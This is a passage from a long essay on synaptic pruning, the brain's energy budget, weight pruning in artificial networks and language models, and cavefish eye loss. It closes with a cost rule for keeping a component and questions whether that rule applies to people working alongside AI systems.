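Pruning is easiest to follow where nerves meet muscles, because the synapses there are large and accessible. Motor neurons in the spinal cord send axons to muscles, and each muscle fibre has a single site where an axon can connect. According to *Fundamental Molecules and Mechanisms for Forming and Maintaining Neuromuscular Synapses*, about half a dozen axons share that site in the embryo, and eventually only one remains. *Differences in the constituent fiber types contribute to the intermuscular variation* reports that in rodents up to about ten axons share the site at first, and that pruning ends three weeks after birth. The timing differs between muscles. *Morphological variability is greater at developing than mature mouse neuromuscular junctions* found that in week-old mice, several axons still shared 18 to 19 per cent of the sites in three paw muscles,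 but about 36 per cent in an abdominal muscle.

No motor neurons die in this process. Suppose that 100 motor neurons supply 1,000 muscle fibres, and that each fibre starts with six inputs. That makes 6,000 connections, an average of 60 per neuron. When each fibre has only one input left, there are 1,000 connections, an average of 10 per neuron. The average neuron has lost five-sixths of its fibres, but it would be odd to call it disconnected and not quite right to call it reduced. It now controls its remaining ten fibres alone, whereas before it supplied only one of the six inputs to each.

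The axons at a neuromuscular junction compete. *Terminal Schwann cell and vacant site mediated synapse elimination* describes how, when two are left, one spreads as the other retreats. Turney and Lichtman (2012), in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*, point out that the retreating axon withdraws from its contact sites gradually, whereas a damaged axon breaks down suddenly. When they removed the stronger axon with a laser, the axon that had been about to disappear grew into the empty sites and took over.

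So the losing axon would have worked perfectly well, and was being eliminated only because another axon was doing the same job. The competition appears to favour the most active axon, but nobody yet fully understands the mechanism.

### Synapse counts over a lifetime

The neurologist Peter Huttenlocher established that the human cortex also makes more synapses than it keeps. He studied about 50 brains in all, most of them from babies and small children who had died suddenly. His first count, *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), covers one area of the frontal lobe in 21 brains, from a newborn's to a 90-year-old's. Newborns already had about as many synapses per cubic millimetre as adults, though the synapses looked immature. The density peaked between the ages of one and two, at about 50 per cent above the adult average, and fell until age 16. It then stayed at around 1.1 billion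 synapses per cubic millimetre until age 72. It was about 13 per cent lower in four brains from people aged 74 to 90.

A drop from 150 per cent of the adult level to 100 per cent is a loss of one-third. The density of neurons fell only slightly over the same years, so most of the lost synapses must have belonged to neurons that survived.

Huttenlocher and Dabholkar (1997), in *Regional differences in synaptogenesis in human cerebral cortex*, found that synapse density rises and falls on different schedules in different cortical areas. According to UChicago Medicine's *Connections in brain provide clues to learning* (1997), density in the auditory cortex peaked at three months and declined until age 12, while density in the frontal area peaked at three and a half years and declined until mid-adolescence. The 1979 count had put the peak in the same strip of frontal cortex at one to two years.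 With so few brains of any given age, the estimated peak can easily shift by a year or two.

Later research also revised the age at which the decline ends. In *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011) counted dendritic spines, where most excitatory synapses form, in people from newborn to 91. Children had two to three times as many spines per length of dendrite as adults. Spine density began to fall around puberty and did not level out until about 30. Huttenlocher could hardly have noticed this late decline, because his 1979 sample contained only one brain from between the ages of 15 and 32.

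If childhood values are two to three times adult ones, half to two-thirds of the spines disappear. The review *The synaptic hypothesis of schizophrenia version III* reports that synapse density falls by about 40 per cent from childhood through adolescence. The figures differ partly because some researchers count synapses in a volume of tissue and others count spines along a dendrite. Density can also fall without any loss of synapses or spines if the tissue or dendrite grows. This possibility is a weaker objection to the findings of Petanjek and colleagues than to Huttenlocher's, because the dendrites Petanjek's group studied reach adult length in the third year of life, well before the decline.

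For *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* (2023), Wildenberg, Li and colleagues reconstructed pieces of monkey visual cortex from electron microscope images. In the upper layers, the number of spine synapses per micrometre of dendrite rose from 0.31 at seven days old to 2.44 at 75 days, then fell 65 per cent to 0.86 at 3,000 days, or about eight years. But the researchers had one monkey at each age, so their counts cannot show when in those eight years the loss took place. Older counts reviewed in *Longitudinal analysis of the developing rhesus monkey brain using magnetic resonance imaging* show synapse density declining in the visual cortex after age two, with no net loss in the prefrontal cortex until age three.

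Wildenberg and colleagues also found axons in the middle of being pruned. One branch of an axon would end in a swollen bulb, a sign that it was retracting, while its other branches still had normal synapses. Motor neurons similarly withdraw some of their branches in a muscle while keeping others.

Synapse numbers rose and fell at about the same number of days after birth in mice as in monkeys, although the animals have very different lifespans and experiences. The researchers infer that genes set the schedule. Genes may well determine when pruning happens, but the competition between axons suggests that activity plays a large part in determining which synapses are lost.

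### Which cells remove synapses

In the standard account, the brain removes a synapse in three steps. Differences in activity make some synapses weaker than others. Complement proteins, which the immune system uses to mark bacteria and damaged cells, then attach to the weaker synapses. Finally, microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, engulf the marked synapses. Astrocytes, a type of support cell, may also engulf some.

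The first evidence for this account came from the visual system. In mice, inputs from the two eyes overlap at first in a relay station deep in the brain, then separate into distinct zones by about ten days after birth. Beth Stevens and colleagues reported in 2007 that the complement protein C1q gathers at synapses during this period, and that the inputs do not fully separate in mice lacking either C1q or C3, a protein that acts later in the complement cascade. According to *Modeling Alzheimer's disease with brain organoids*, microglia probably engulf the marked synapses, because microglia carry a receptor for C3, but the exact steps are still unclear.

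A study of the spinal cord strongly supports complement's role in pruning. In *C3 and CD47 mediate sensory-motor circuit refinement during spinal cord development*, Florez-Paz and Mentis (2026) examined the nerve fibres that signal how far a muscle has stretched. In adults, these fibres do not connect to the motor neurons of the opposing muscle. In young mice without C3, motor neurons had about 30 per cent more synapses from such fibres than normal, and many of the extra ones were wrong connections. Florez-Paz and Mentis labelled fibres from a calf muscle in one colour and motor neurons of the opposing shin muscle in another. At about a week old, normal mice had almost no synapses between the two, whereas in mice without C3 about 55 per cent of the shin motor neurons had them.

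The extra synapses worked, and the pups were slower to turn over when placed on their backs. The number of motor neurons was normal, so only the wiring had gone wrong. Unexpectedly, mice without CD47, a protein that protects some synapses in the brain, had much the same faults. The synapse counts come from only three mice in each group.

It is less clear that microglia remove the synapses. According to *Microglia remodel synapses by presynaptic trogocytosis and spine head filopodia induction*, nobody had directly observed them engulfing synapses until 2018. The paper describes direct observations of microglia in cultured brain tissue nibbling pieces off the sending side of synapses. The review *Making tracks* still describes direct evidence for the standard account as scarce. It distinguishes culling, in which microglia cut a connection themselves, from scavenging, in which neurons drop the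 connection and microglia clear the debris.

The most direct test is to raise animals without microglia. In *Typical development of synaptic and neuronal properties can proceed without microglia*, O’Keeffe, Booker and colleagues (2025) studied mice that lack part of a gene's control region and so have no microglia at any age. At two and four weeks old, neurons in the hippocampus had normal numbers of spines and normal synaptic currents. The inputs from the two eyes separated on schedule. Astrocytes had not visibly taken over the removal of synapses, since they contained no more synaptic material than usual, although the researchers do not rule out that astrocytes compensate in some other way. Microglia were necessary for some parts of development, such as closing a gap at one boundary of the cortex before birth.

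Other experiments support this. *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells* describes work in which killing the microglia with a drug did not affect pruning in the smell system or in the part of the cortex that serves the whiskers, and suggests that earlier studies overstated the role of microglia.

O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest two reasons why the older results were so different. In some studies, researchers had deleted complement genes throughout the body, and complement also affects metabolism, blood vessels and the migration of young neurons. In others, the microglia were present but abnormal, which may be worse than having none. The first explanation has further support because the mice without microglia also had over 95 per cent less C1q gene activity in their brains, yet their eye inputs still separated. If C1q were an indispensable mark,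 these mice should have failed in the same way as the mice without C1q.

Florez-Paz and Mentis also deleted the genes they studied throughout the body, so the same doubt applies to their claim that microglia remove the faulty spinal synapses. In O'Keeffe and colleagues' tests, pups without microglia turned over normally, whereas pups without C3 were slow. This counts against the claim but does not refute it, because O'Keeffe and colleagues did not examine synapses in the spinal cord.

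At least in the circuits researchers have checked, a brain can refine its connections without microglia. Much of the selection probably happens among the neurons themselves, as it does at the muscle, with microglia often clearing away connections afterwards rather than choosing which ones to remove.

### Adolescence is not only a time of loss

The human counts suggested that synapses multiply in childhood and thin out in adolescence. Egashira, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic compartment-specific spine formation in layer 5 neurons underlies cortical circuit maturation*, mapped the spines over whole neurons in mice and found a more complicated pattern. They studied large pyramidal cells in a deep layer of the cortex, each with one thick main dendrite running towards the brain's surface and many thinner ones. From two weeks old to adulthood, spine density fell slightly on most of the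 dendrites but kept rising on the middle stretch of the main dendrite, where it reached more than ten times the density of the sparsest parts. The increase depended on normal sensory experience.

Earlier microscopes missed many of these spines, and most earlier studies examined only short pieces of dendrite. Petanjek and colleagues, for example, counted spines on the thinner dendrites of human neurons but not on the main trunk, so they could not have detected a dense stretch like the one in mice even if people have one. Egashira and colleagues also found a decline on the thinner dendrites in mice.

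The mouse result doesn't rule out a real decline in humans, because it concerns one type of neuron, and upper-layer pyramidal cells in the same mice had no such dense stretch. Mice may also be a poor guide to human adolescence, since Wildenberg and colleagues found that synapses in the mouse visual cortex were still increasing at 105 days, well into adulthood. But the new evidence makes it unsafe to equate maturing with losing connections.

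Many researchers have attributed schizophrenia to excessive pruning in adolescence. In three mouse models of the condition, Egashira and colleagues found that young neurons failed to add spines to the stretch of dendrite that normally becomes dense with them, rather than removing too many elsewhere. If people are similar, at least some cases involve connections that never formed.

### Pruning an artificial network

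An artificial neural network also consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures the network's errors on a set of examples. After training, engineers often delete some weights to save memory and computation. They score each weight's importance, set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, train the rest a little more, and repeat if they want a smaller network.

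The obvious score is the size of the weight, but a large weight can be unimportant. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed a better score in 1989, under the name Optimal Brain Damage. If a weight changes by a small amount d, the loss changes by approximately

g · d + ½ · h · d²

Here g is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and h is the second derivative, or how sharply the slope itself changes. At the end of training the slope is close to zero, so the first term drops out. Deleting a weight w means changing it by −w, which gives the score:

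score = ½ · h · w²

The score estimates how much the loss will rise if the weight goes. Take a network with two weights:

| Weight | Value (w) | Second derivative (h) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.0 | ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 |

A is four times as large as B, yet A is the one to delete, because the loss is much less sensitive to it.

The score can mislead because it treats each weight separately. Suppose the loss is (u + v − 2)², and the weights u and v both equal 1 after training, so the loss is zero. The second derivative with respect to each weight is 2, which gives each a score of 1. Deleting u raises the loss to 1, but a little more training moves v from 1 to 2 and returns the loss to zero. Either weight is dispensable as long as the other remains, but deleting both raises the loss to 4. A weight's contribution therefore depends on what could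 replace it, as with the axon that Turney and Lichtman saw take over a junction.

### How much of a language model can go

Size is a poor guide to which weights can be removed from language models, too. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares pruning methods by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. OPT-125M, a small model, has a perplexity of 27.6 before pruning. Deleting half its weights by size alone raises this to 200, while five other methods that delete the same share raise it to between 31 and 39.

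A good method can delete a substantial part of a larger model with little loss of accuracy. *ROSE* (2026) removes individual weights in a single pass from LLaMA3-8B, which has eight billion. Average accuracy on seven tests was 70.0 per cent for the whole model, 69.6 with 30 per cent of the weights removed, 68.5 with 40 per cent removed and 65.6 with half removed.

Larger models lose less accuracy when pruned. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing half of Qwen3-32B lowered its average accuracy from 72.1 to 66.5 per cent, while removing half of the much smaller Qwen3-4B lowered it from 65.4 to 47.6 per cent. Random guessing would score about 36 per cent on tests of this kind, so the smaller model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This is structured pruning, which deletes weights in whole groups, such as all those belonging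 to one unit, and so is closer to the death of a neuron than to the loss of a synapse.

Models collapse when too many of their weights are removed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) puts the limit for single-pass methods at roughly 70 per cent, while methods that prune repeatedly can keep a model working with 90 per cent removed, though its performance may still suffer. At that level, the best method in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* leaves OPT-125M with a perplexity of 80, nearly three times that of the unpruned model.

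The limit also depends on how engineers measure importance. Most methods run sample text through the model and keep the weights that matter for that text. *OBC-Prune* (2026) tested this on a small model trained to reason through problems. With the usual samples, the model's accuracy fell below 5 per cent between 60 and 70 per cent pruning. With samples chosen for their bearing on the outcome, it stayed above 5 per cent until 80 per cent pruning, but was already down to about 6 per cent at 70. Models pruned with the usual samples also tended to produce rambling answers. Pruning can therefore remove weights that the model needs for its actual tasks if the sample text does not reveal their importance.

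### Selection without protection

In a loose sense, brains and engineers both keep connections that contribute to the whole, but they select them by a proxy for contribution, such as recent activity in a brain or the effect on a sample of text in a language model. The resemblance is limited, because an engineer chooses the loss and can compute a score for every weight, while an axon at a muscle fibre responds only to nearby conditions. Engineers prune to save memory and computing time. Synapses also use energy, but a brain keeps forming new ones while it removes others.

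Neither process protects a connection for its own sake. The Optimal Brain Damage score has no term for how long a weight has existed or how much it contributed earlier in training, and an axon that has worked at a junction for weeks can still lose its connection there. Anyone who applied a similar score to the AI agents or people in a workflow would have to add such protection.

For premise 2, the difference between neurons and their connections matters more than the similarity between brains and software. A brain can keep a neuron for life while removing most of its original connections. If a network of people and AI systems preserved people in this way, a person could be secure as a member and still lose their part in any particular task to something that did it better. Motor neurons do fairly well in this process, because each ends up with some fibres that it alone controls. But they compete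 with other motor neurons, which have much the same abilities.

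## What energy costs lead a brain to do

A neuron can work well and still use more energy than its work is worth. What happens then depends on how the neuron uses that energy. Some of it goes to firing, and a brain can save that part by having the neuron fire less. The rest keeps the neuron alive and ready to fire, and the brain can save most of that only by removing the neuron.

### The brain's energy budget

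The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) puts the share in children closer to half. *The restless brain* reports that a mental task often adds less than 5 per cent to the energy the brain was already using.

Cells get energy from a molecule called ATP, and neurons use much of theirs to pump sodium. A neuron at rest maintains a voltage across its membrane, the resting potential, by constantly pumping sodium ions out. When it fires, sodium rushes in, and the signal (a spike, or action potential) travels down the axon. At each synapse, the spike can release a transmitter, usually glutamate, which opens channels in the next neuron and lets in more sodium. The neurons must then pump all of this sodium out, using one ATP molecule for every three ions.

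Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up this energy use for the grey matter of rodents, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They attributed 47 per cent of the energy for signalling to spikes, 34 per cent to the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons and 13 per cent to resting potentials. The figure for spikes was too high because it relied on an old measurement in the giant axon of the squid, where a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs. In the main neurons of the mammalian cortex, the excess is only about 24 per cent. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, revised the figures to 21 per cent for spikes, 50 per cent for receiving neurons and 20 per cent for resting potentials. More corrections may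 follow, since *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that these budgets underestimate the energy a synapse uses to recycle its vesicles, the tiny bubbles that hold transmitter.

None of these percentages includes housekeeping, such as rebuilding the cell's membranes and internal skeleton. For *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (2016), Engl, Jolivet and colleagues blocked housekeeping processes one at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured the change in oxygen use. Renewing one of the two main kinds of skeleton filament accounted for 25 per cent of the slices' oxygen use, renewing the other for 22 per cent, and making fats for 18 per cent. Making proteins accounted for little of it. Howarth and colleagues cite estimates of housekeeping's total share of energy use that range from 25 per cent in rodent grey matter to 50 per cent in the whole brain.

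A neuron's upkeep is the energy it uses for housekeeping and for maintaining its resting potential, whether or not it fires. In Howarth and colleagues' energy budget, upkeep takes 40 per cent of the cortex's energy if housekeeping takes a quarter of the total, and 60 per cent if housekeeping takes half. Lennie's figures for the human cortex imply about 85 per cent, mainly because Howarth and colleagues assumed an average of four spikes a second per neuron, while Lennie calculated that human neurons can sustain only a small fraction of that. Other researchers estimate a much lower share for upkeep. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex* describes work in which non-signalling use is only a quarter as large as signalling use, though researchers differ on where to draw the line between the two.

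The upkeep share is quite uncertain but substantial by every estimate, and upkeep grows with the number of neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent. Neurons in bigger brains therefore don't seem to use less energy each.

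### How few neurons can be active at once

Lennie worked out how much firing the human cortex can sustain:

1. One spike uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, roughly half of them in the neurons that receive the signal. This is nearly three times what the same neuron uses each second to maintain its resting potential.
2. The whole cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Half of this goes on pumping ions, and resting potentials take most of that half. About 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute are left for the ion pumping that spikes require.
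3. Divided among 19 billion cortical neurons, this is enough for 0.16 spikes a second each, or one spike every six seconds.

A neuron sending a strong signal fires much faster than that. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, and every other neuron stays silent, only 1 neuron in 312 can be sending one at any moment, which is still about 60 million neurons.

The estimate depends on many uncertain quantities. When Lennie chose values that all lowered the energy needed per spike, the average rate rose to 0.94 spikes a second, which by the same arithmetic is about 1 neuron in 53. Correcting only the energy used by the spike itself, as Howarth and colleagues did for rodents, would change the estimate from 1 in 312 to roughly 1 in 230. Lennie thought between 1 in 25 and 1 in 63 neurons might be active in visual cortex during strong stimulation. Attwell and Laughlin's limit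 for rodents was 15 per cent of neurons.

By all of these figures, most of the cortex is quiet at any given moment. If cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain does now, and at 13 spikes a second it would use more than the whole body. Since the total energy supply hardly changes, one region can do more only if others do less. Lennie suggests that this limit is part of the reason for attention.

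### Why it is efficient for most neurons to be silent

A limited energy supply explains why few neurons fire, but not why a brain has so many neurons that are silent most of the time. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, explained this by asking which level of activity gives the most information for a given amount of energy.

Suppose that in each short time step a neuron is either silent, at a cost of 1, or active, at a cost of r. A fraction p of the neurons is active. If the neurons fire independently and there is no noise, the information each one carries is

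H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, this is 1 bit when p is one half, because a neuron that is equally likely to be on or off is the hardest to predict. It is zero when the neuron never fires or always fires. The average cost per neuron is

C = (1 − p) + rp

To find the p that makes H/C as large as possible, set its derivative to zero, which gives

[1 + (r − 1)p] · [log(1 − p) − log p] = (r − 1) · H

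Write out H and multiply out the brackets. The terms containing p log p cancel, and what remains simplifies to

r log(1 − p) = log p

So p = (1 − p)^r, or, in the form in which the result usually appears,

(1 − p) + (1 − p)^r = 1

This equation is the simplest case of a result that Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry derived in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* for signals with any number of possible values and any set of costs. They also showed that only the ratio between the costs matters, so it makes no difference whether the unit is one ATP molecule or a million. Noise can change the best code substantially.

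Solving the equation for a few values of r gives:

| Cost of activity (r) | Best active fraction (p) | Bits per unit of energy at best p | Bits per unit of energy at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The more energy activity requires, the less active the best network is. Levy and Baxter found the same for neurons whose output is graded rather than on or off.

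A quiet network also needs more neurons, because each one carries less information. Suppose r is 100 and a network has to send 100 bits in one time step. It could use 100 neurons, each active half the time, using 5,050 units of energy. At the most efficient active fraction, each neuron carries only about 0.21 bits, so the network needs about 470 neurons but uses only about 2,040 units. If r is only 2, the most efficient network has 104 neurons and uses 4 per cent less energy than the 100-neuron network.

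When activity uses most of the energy, it is efficient to have many neurons and use each one rarely. When upkeep uses most of it, a quiet neuron needs almost as much energy as a busy one, so it is more efficient to remove some neurons and use the rest more. A neuron that never fires is wasteful in either case. It needs full upkeep, but its silence carries no information because it could not have fired.

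Lennie applied this to human neurons. Ten spikes in a fifth of a second use more than 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting potential for that long, so the best active fraction is about 3 per cent. If the energy used by a silent neuron also includes housekeeping and its share of support cells, Lennie's figures give an r of about 50 and a best fraction of about 6 per cent. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* uses values of r between 1.3 and 2.1 and arrives at 30 to 40 per cent. The case for a mostly silent cortex therefore depends on how accurate the estimate of r is.

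Some independent evidence suggests that brains are economical in this sense. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* describes experiments in which researchers artificially strengthened or weakened two kinds of synapse in the visual pathway. Stronger synapses always carried more information per second, but information per unit of energy was greatest at the natural strength. Spare capacity also uses energy. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* reports that the light-sensing cells with the highest maximum information rates use more energy for each bit and more energy even when they signal little. An animal with better eyes than it needs therefore wastes energy even when there is little to see.

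### Growing too much and deleting the weak

Synapses also use energy when idle, partly because their vesicles leak protons that the cell has to keep replacing (*Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment*). This makes the developing brain's surplus synapses seem wasteful, since most of them will have to be removed.

*Synaptic Pruning in Development* (Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin, 1998) modelled a network that stores memories as patterns of active neurons. Its synapses are Hebbian, meaning that a synapse gets stronger when the two neurons it connects are active together. The network recalls a memory by recovering the original pattern from a damaged version. If energy limits the number and strength of the synapses, memory is best when the network first grows a surplus of synapses and then deletes the weakest.

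Before a network has learned anything, there is no basis for choosing one synapse over another, so a network that grows only as many as it has the energy to maintain ends up with an arbitrary selection. Growing a surplus lets the network learn first and then keep the synapses that turned out to matter.

Chechik and colleagues proved that, in a model of Hebbian synapses with no limit on resources, the best policy is to leave every synapse as learning made it. Weak synapses hold a little correct information, but not enough to justify keeping them when the number of synapses is limited. For Hebbian synapses, this contradicts earlier explanations that pruning removes mistaken connections.

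In *Neuronal Regulation Implements Efficient Synaptic Pruning*, the same researchers looked for a way that neurons could do this without anything ranking the synapses. In their model, every synapse weakens over time, and each neuron compensates by multiplying all its inputs by the same factor to restore their total strength. If a neuron has two inputs, of strength 10 and 2, and each loses 1 per round, they first fall to 9 and 1. The neuron then multiplies both by 1.2 to restore the total of 12, giving 10.8 and 1.2. After the second round they are at about 11.8 and 0.2, and in the third the weaker one disappears.

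The simulated networks recalled memories best when this process removed 40 to 60 per cent of their synapses. Networks that lost synapses at random collapsed after losing only about 20 per cent. These networks are a simple model of memory, so the result shows only that saving energy could explain why children's brains grow surplus synapses and then prune them. The model's energy limit also applies to the adult network, whereas a real child has to fuel the surplus synapses until they are pruned.

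### What happens when food runs short

Energy can also become scarce long after a brain has developed. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, fed adult male mice so little that they fell to 85 per cent of their normal weight over two to three weeks. The researchers then recorded neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes. The mice ate their fill before each recording, so immediate hunger does not explain the results.

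The currents that excite these neurons were 29 per cent smaller than in well-fed mice, and so was the energy needed to reverse them. The neurons still fired at the normal rate because two changes inside the cells made up for the weaker input. The same current produced a bigger voltage change, and the resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the level that triggers a spike.

This made the neurons less precise. A neuron so close to its trigger level sometimes fires because of a random fluctuation. Neurons in this part of the cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice they responded to a 32 per cent broader range of angles. The mice were also worse at telling similar images apart.

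Doses of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the precision. The loss of precision therefore seems to be a regulated response to low fat reserves rather than damage from starvation. This response may not be universal, since *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, from the same laboratory, found that it differs between males and females.

Excitatory currents account for about 57 per cent of signalling energy on the figures that Padamsey and colleagues use, so the mice's 29 per cent cut in these currents saved about 17 per cent of that energy. If signalling uses between half and three-quarters of the tissue's energy, the total saving was roughly 8 to 12 per cent. To save as much by removing neurons, a mouse would have to lose about a tenth of those in the region, and they would still be gone when food returned. Reducing what every neuron does is a much better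 response to a shortage that may soon end. In the terms used for components generally, the neurons were temporarily reduced, and none was disconnected or removed.

Padamsey and colleagues cite work showing that hungry fruit flies shut down the pathways they need to form long-term memories. The shutdown is temporary, and the flies keep the neurons. If researchers switch the pathways back on, the flies can form long-term memories again, but far fewer survive.

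### Eyes in the dark

Evolution can produce lasting energy savings, and the standard example is the loss of eyes in cave animals. The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small fish with a river form that can see and a cave form that has no eyes. In permanent darkness, eyes are useless but still take energy to build and maintain, so fish without them should have an advantage, especially where food is scarce.

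That explanation is plausible, but biologists have not settled on it. In its favour, cavefish have evolved several other ways to save energy. *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014) found that river fish use more oxygen during the day and that cavefish have lost this rhythm, which saves them 27 per cent of their energy. This saving comes from losing the daily rhythm, though people sometimes mistake it for the energy eyes use. It supports the energy explanation only by suggesting that cavefish have been under pressure to save energy.

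Even that pressure is in doubt. According to *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, the biologist Breder, who had perhaps more experience than anyone watching these fish in caves, did not think they were short of food, though food may have been scarcer when they first moved in. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes a cave-dwelling fish of the genus *Eigenmannia* that has also lost its eyes but still produces electric fields. Producing these fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy, and the cave fish's fields are on average stronger than those of its surface relatives, so it probably did not lose its eyes to save energy.

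The main alternative explanation for eye loss in cavefish is mutation without selection. In a river, a fish with damaged eyes leaves fewer offspring, so mutations that damage eyes stay rare. In a dark cave these mutations do no harm, so they accumulate over many generations until the eye is gone. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* supports another possibility, that selection favoured other senses and the eyes shrank as a consequence.

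The explanation that cavefish lost their eyes through mutation is no better for premise 2 than the explanation that the eyes used more energy than their usefulness justified. If mutation was the cause, the eyes disappeared even though the fish had enough energy to keep them, because natural selection no longer maintained them. Either way, the lineage lost its eyes over many generations, not within one fish's lifetime, so cavefish are poor evidence about how an individual brain treats the parts it already has.

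### When a component is worth keeping

Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the economics of information with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The more its eyes tell it each second, the better it hunts, but the benefit levels off because "there is only so much meat in a gazelle". The best rate is where a little more information is worth exactly as much as the energy needed to obtain it. A similar comparison works for a whole component. A system does better by keeping the component if

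marginal contribution > upkeep + cost of coordination

A component's marginal contribution is how much worse the system would do if the best available replacement took its place. Any resources the replacement uses to run count against it.

Coordination, which means connecting a component to the others and keeping them working together, takes a lot of energy in brains, so a component that uses little energy itself can still add a lot to the total. *Beyond scaling* (2026) describes how, across 59 mammal species, the volume of white matter, which is mostly long-distance axons, grows as the volume of grey matter raised to the power 1.23. Doubling the grey matter therefore multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. White matter has less than 7 per cent of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insect-eaters and nearly 80 per cent in whales and elephants. Much of the energy this wiring uses goes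 to maintaining it. *Tackling Dysfunction of Mitochondrial Bioenergetics in the Brain* puts the non-signalling share of energy use at 80 per cent in white matter and 30 per cent in grey. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites an estimate that communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation.

To see what a replacement does, go back to the farm with the tractor and consider the horse that used to plough. The numbers are invented, in pounds a week:

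| | Before the tractor | After the tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the horse's ploughing | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the best alternative, after its own costs | 0 | 60 |
| Marginal contribution of the horse | 100 | 40 |
| Upkeep (feed and stable) | 40 | 40 |
| Coordination (harnessing and leading) | 10 | 10 |
| Worth keeping as a plough horse? | Yes, 100 > 50 | No, 40 < 50 |

The horse is as strong as ever, costs no more to feed, and ploughs better than the tractor, but it still loses its place because the tractor is cheap to run. If the tractor does £90 worth of ploughing and costs £30 to run, that leaves the £60 shown in the table.

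Putting the horse out to pasture saves only the £10 for harnessing and leading. The farm still buys its feed and gets nothing in return, so on this arithmetic pasture is worse than the slaughterhouse. A system that followed the rule strictly would spend its own resources keeping a disconnected component only if it expected to need the component again. A farmer who retires a horse to a meadow has a reason that the table leaves out.

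### What the rule assumes

Applying the rule requires measuring contributions and energy costs on the same scale. Energy use can be measured, but nobody knows how much a spike benefits a mouse. Balasubramanian and colleagues say they cannot calculate the best rate for their cheetah without knowing how its success depends on information.

It also applies to only one component at a time. Removing one component can make another indispensable, as with the two interchangeable weights in an artificial network, so a system has to recalculate after every removal.

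The figures in the inequality can change even if no replacement for the component appears. Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, measured glucose inside the neurons of mice and found that a task used less glucose once the mice had learned it. A component that seems to use too much energy at first may use an acceptable amount after practice. The inequality also leaves out what removal would require and how hard it would be to undo, which may be the most important consideration for a mature neuron.

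No part of a brain does this calculation for each neuron. The rules that determine when neurons live, die and fire evolved through their effects on the survival and reproduction of whole animals, so they only need to work well on average. A brain can therefore lose useful neurons early and keep others for life that contribute almost nothing.

Above all, the rule assumes that the whole has a single goal and that a component matters only as a means to it. This is roughly true of a fish, because natural selection favours whatever helps it leave descendants and its eye has no interests of its own. On the farm, the goal is whatever the farmer wants. A farmer who is fond of the horse values its life apart from the ploughing, and may think the pasture well worth £40 a week. People in a network with AI systems have their own, conflicting goals, so anyone judging whether a person was worth keeping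 would first have to decide whose goals the network should serve.

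## Why mature neurons are kept for life

Most of the cells in a person's body are much younger than the person. Yong reports in *Neurons Could Outlive the Bodies That Contain Them* (2013) that cells at the skin's surface are about two weeks old, the oldest red blood cells are about four months old, and liver cells last 10 to 17 months. Most neurons, however, are as old as the person. A brain therefore uses energy to maintain the same cells for eighty years or more, although many of them rarely fire.

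### How many neurons an adult loses

The early counts that led researchers to think healthy people lose many neurons with age could overstate the loss, because they came from thin, flat slices of tissue. A large cell appears in more slices than a small one, so if neurons shrink with age, the count falls even when none has died. According to *Regional and Gender Study of Neuronal Density in Brain during Aging*, influential papers from the 1950s onwards put the loss at 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the method and the type of neuron. Newer methods sample the tissue in three dimensions and need no assumptions about the size or shape of the cells.

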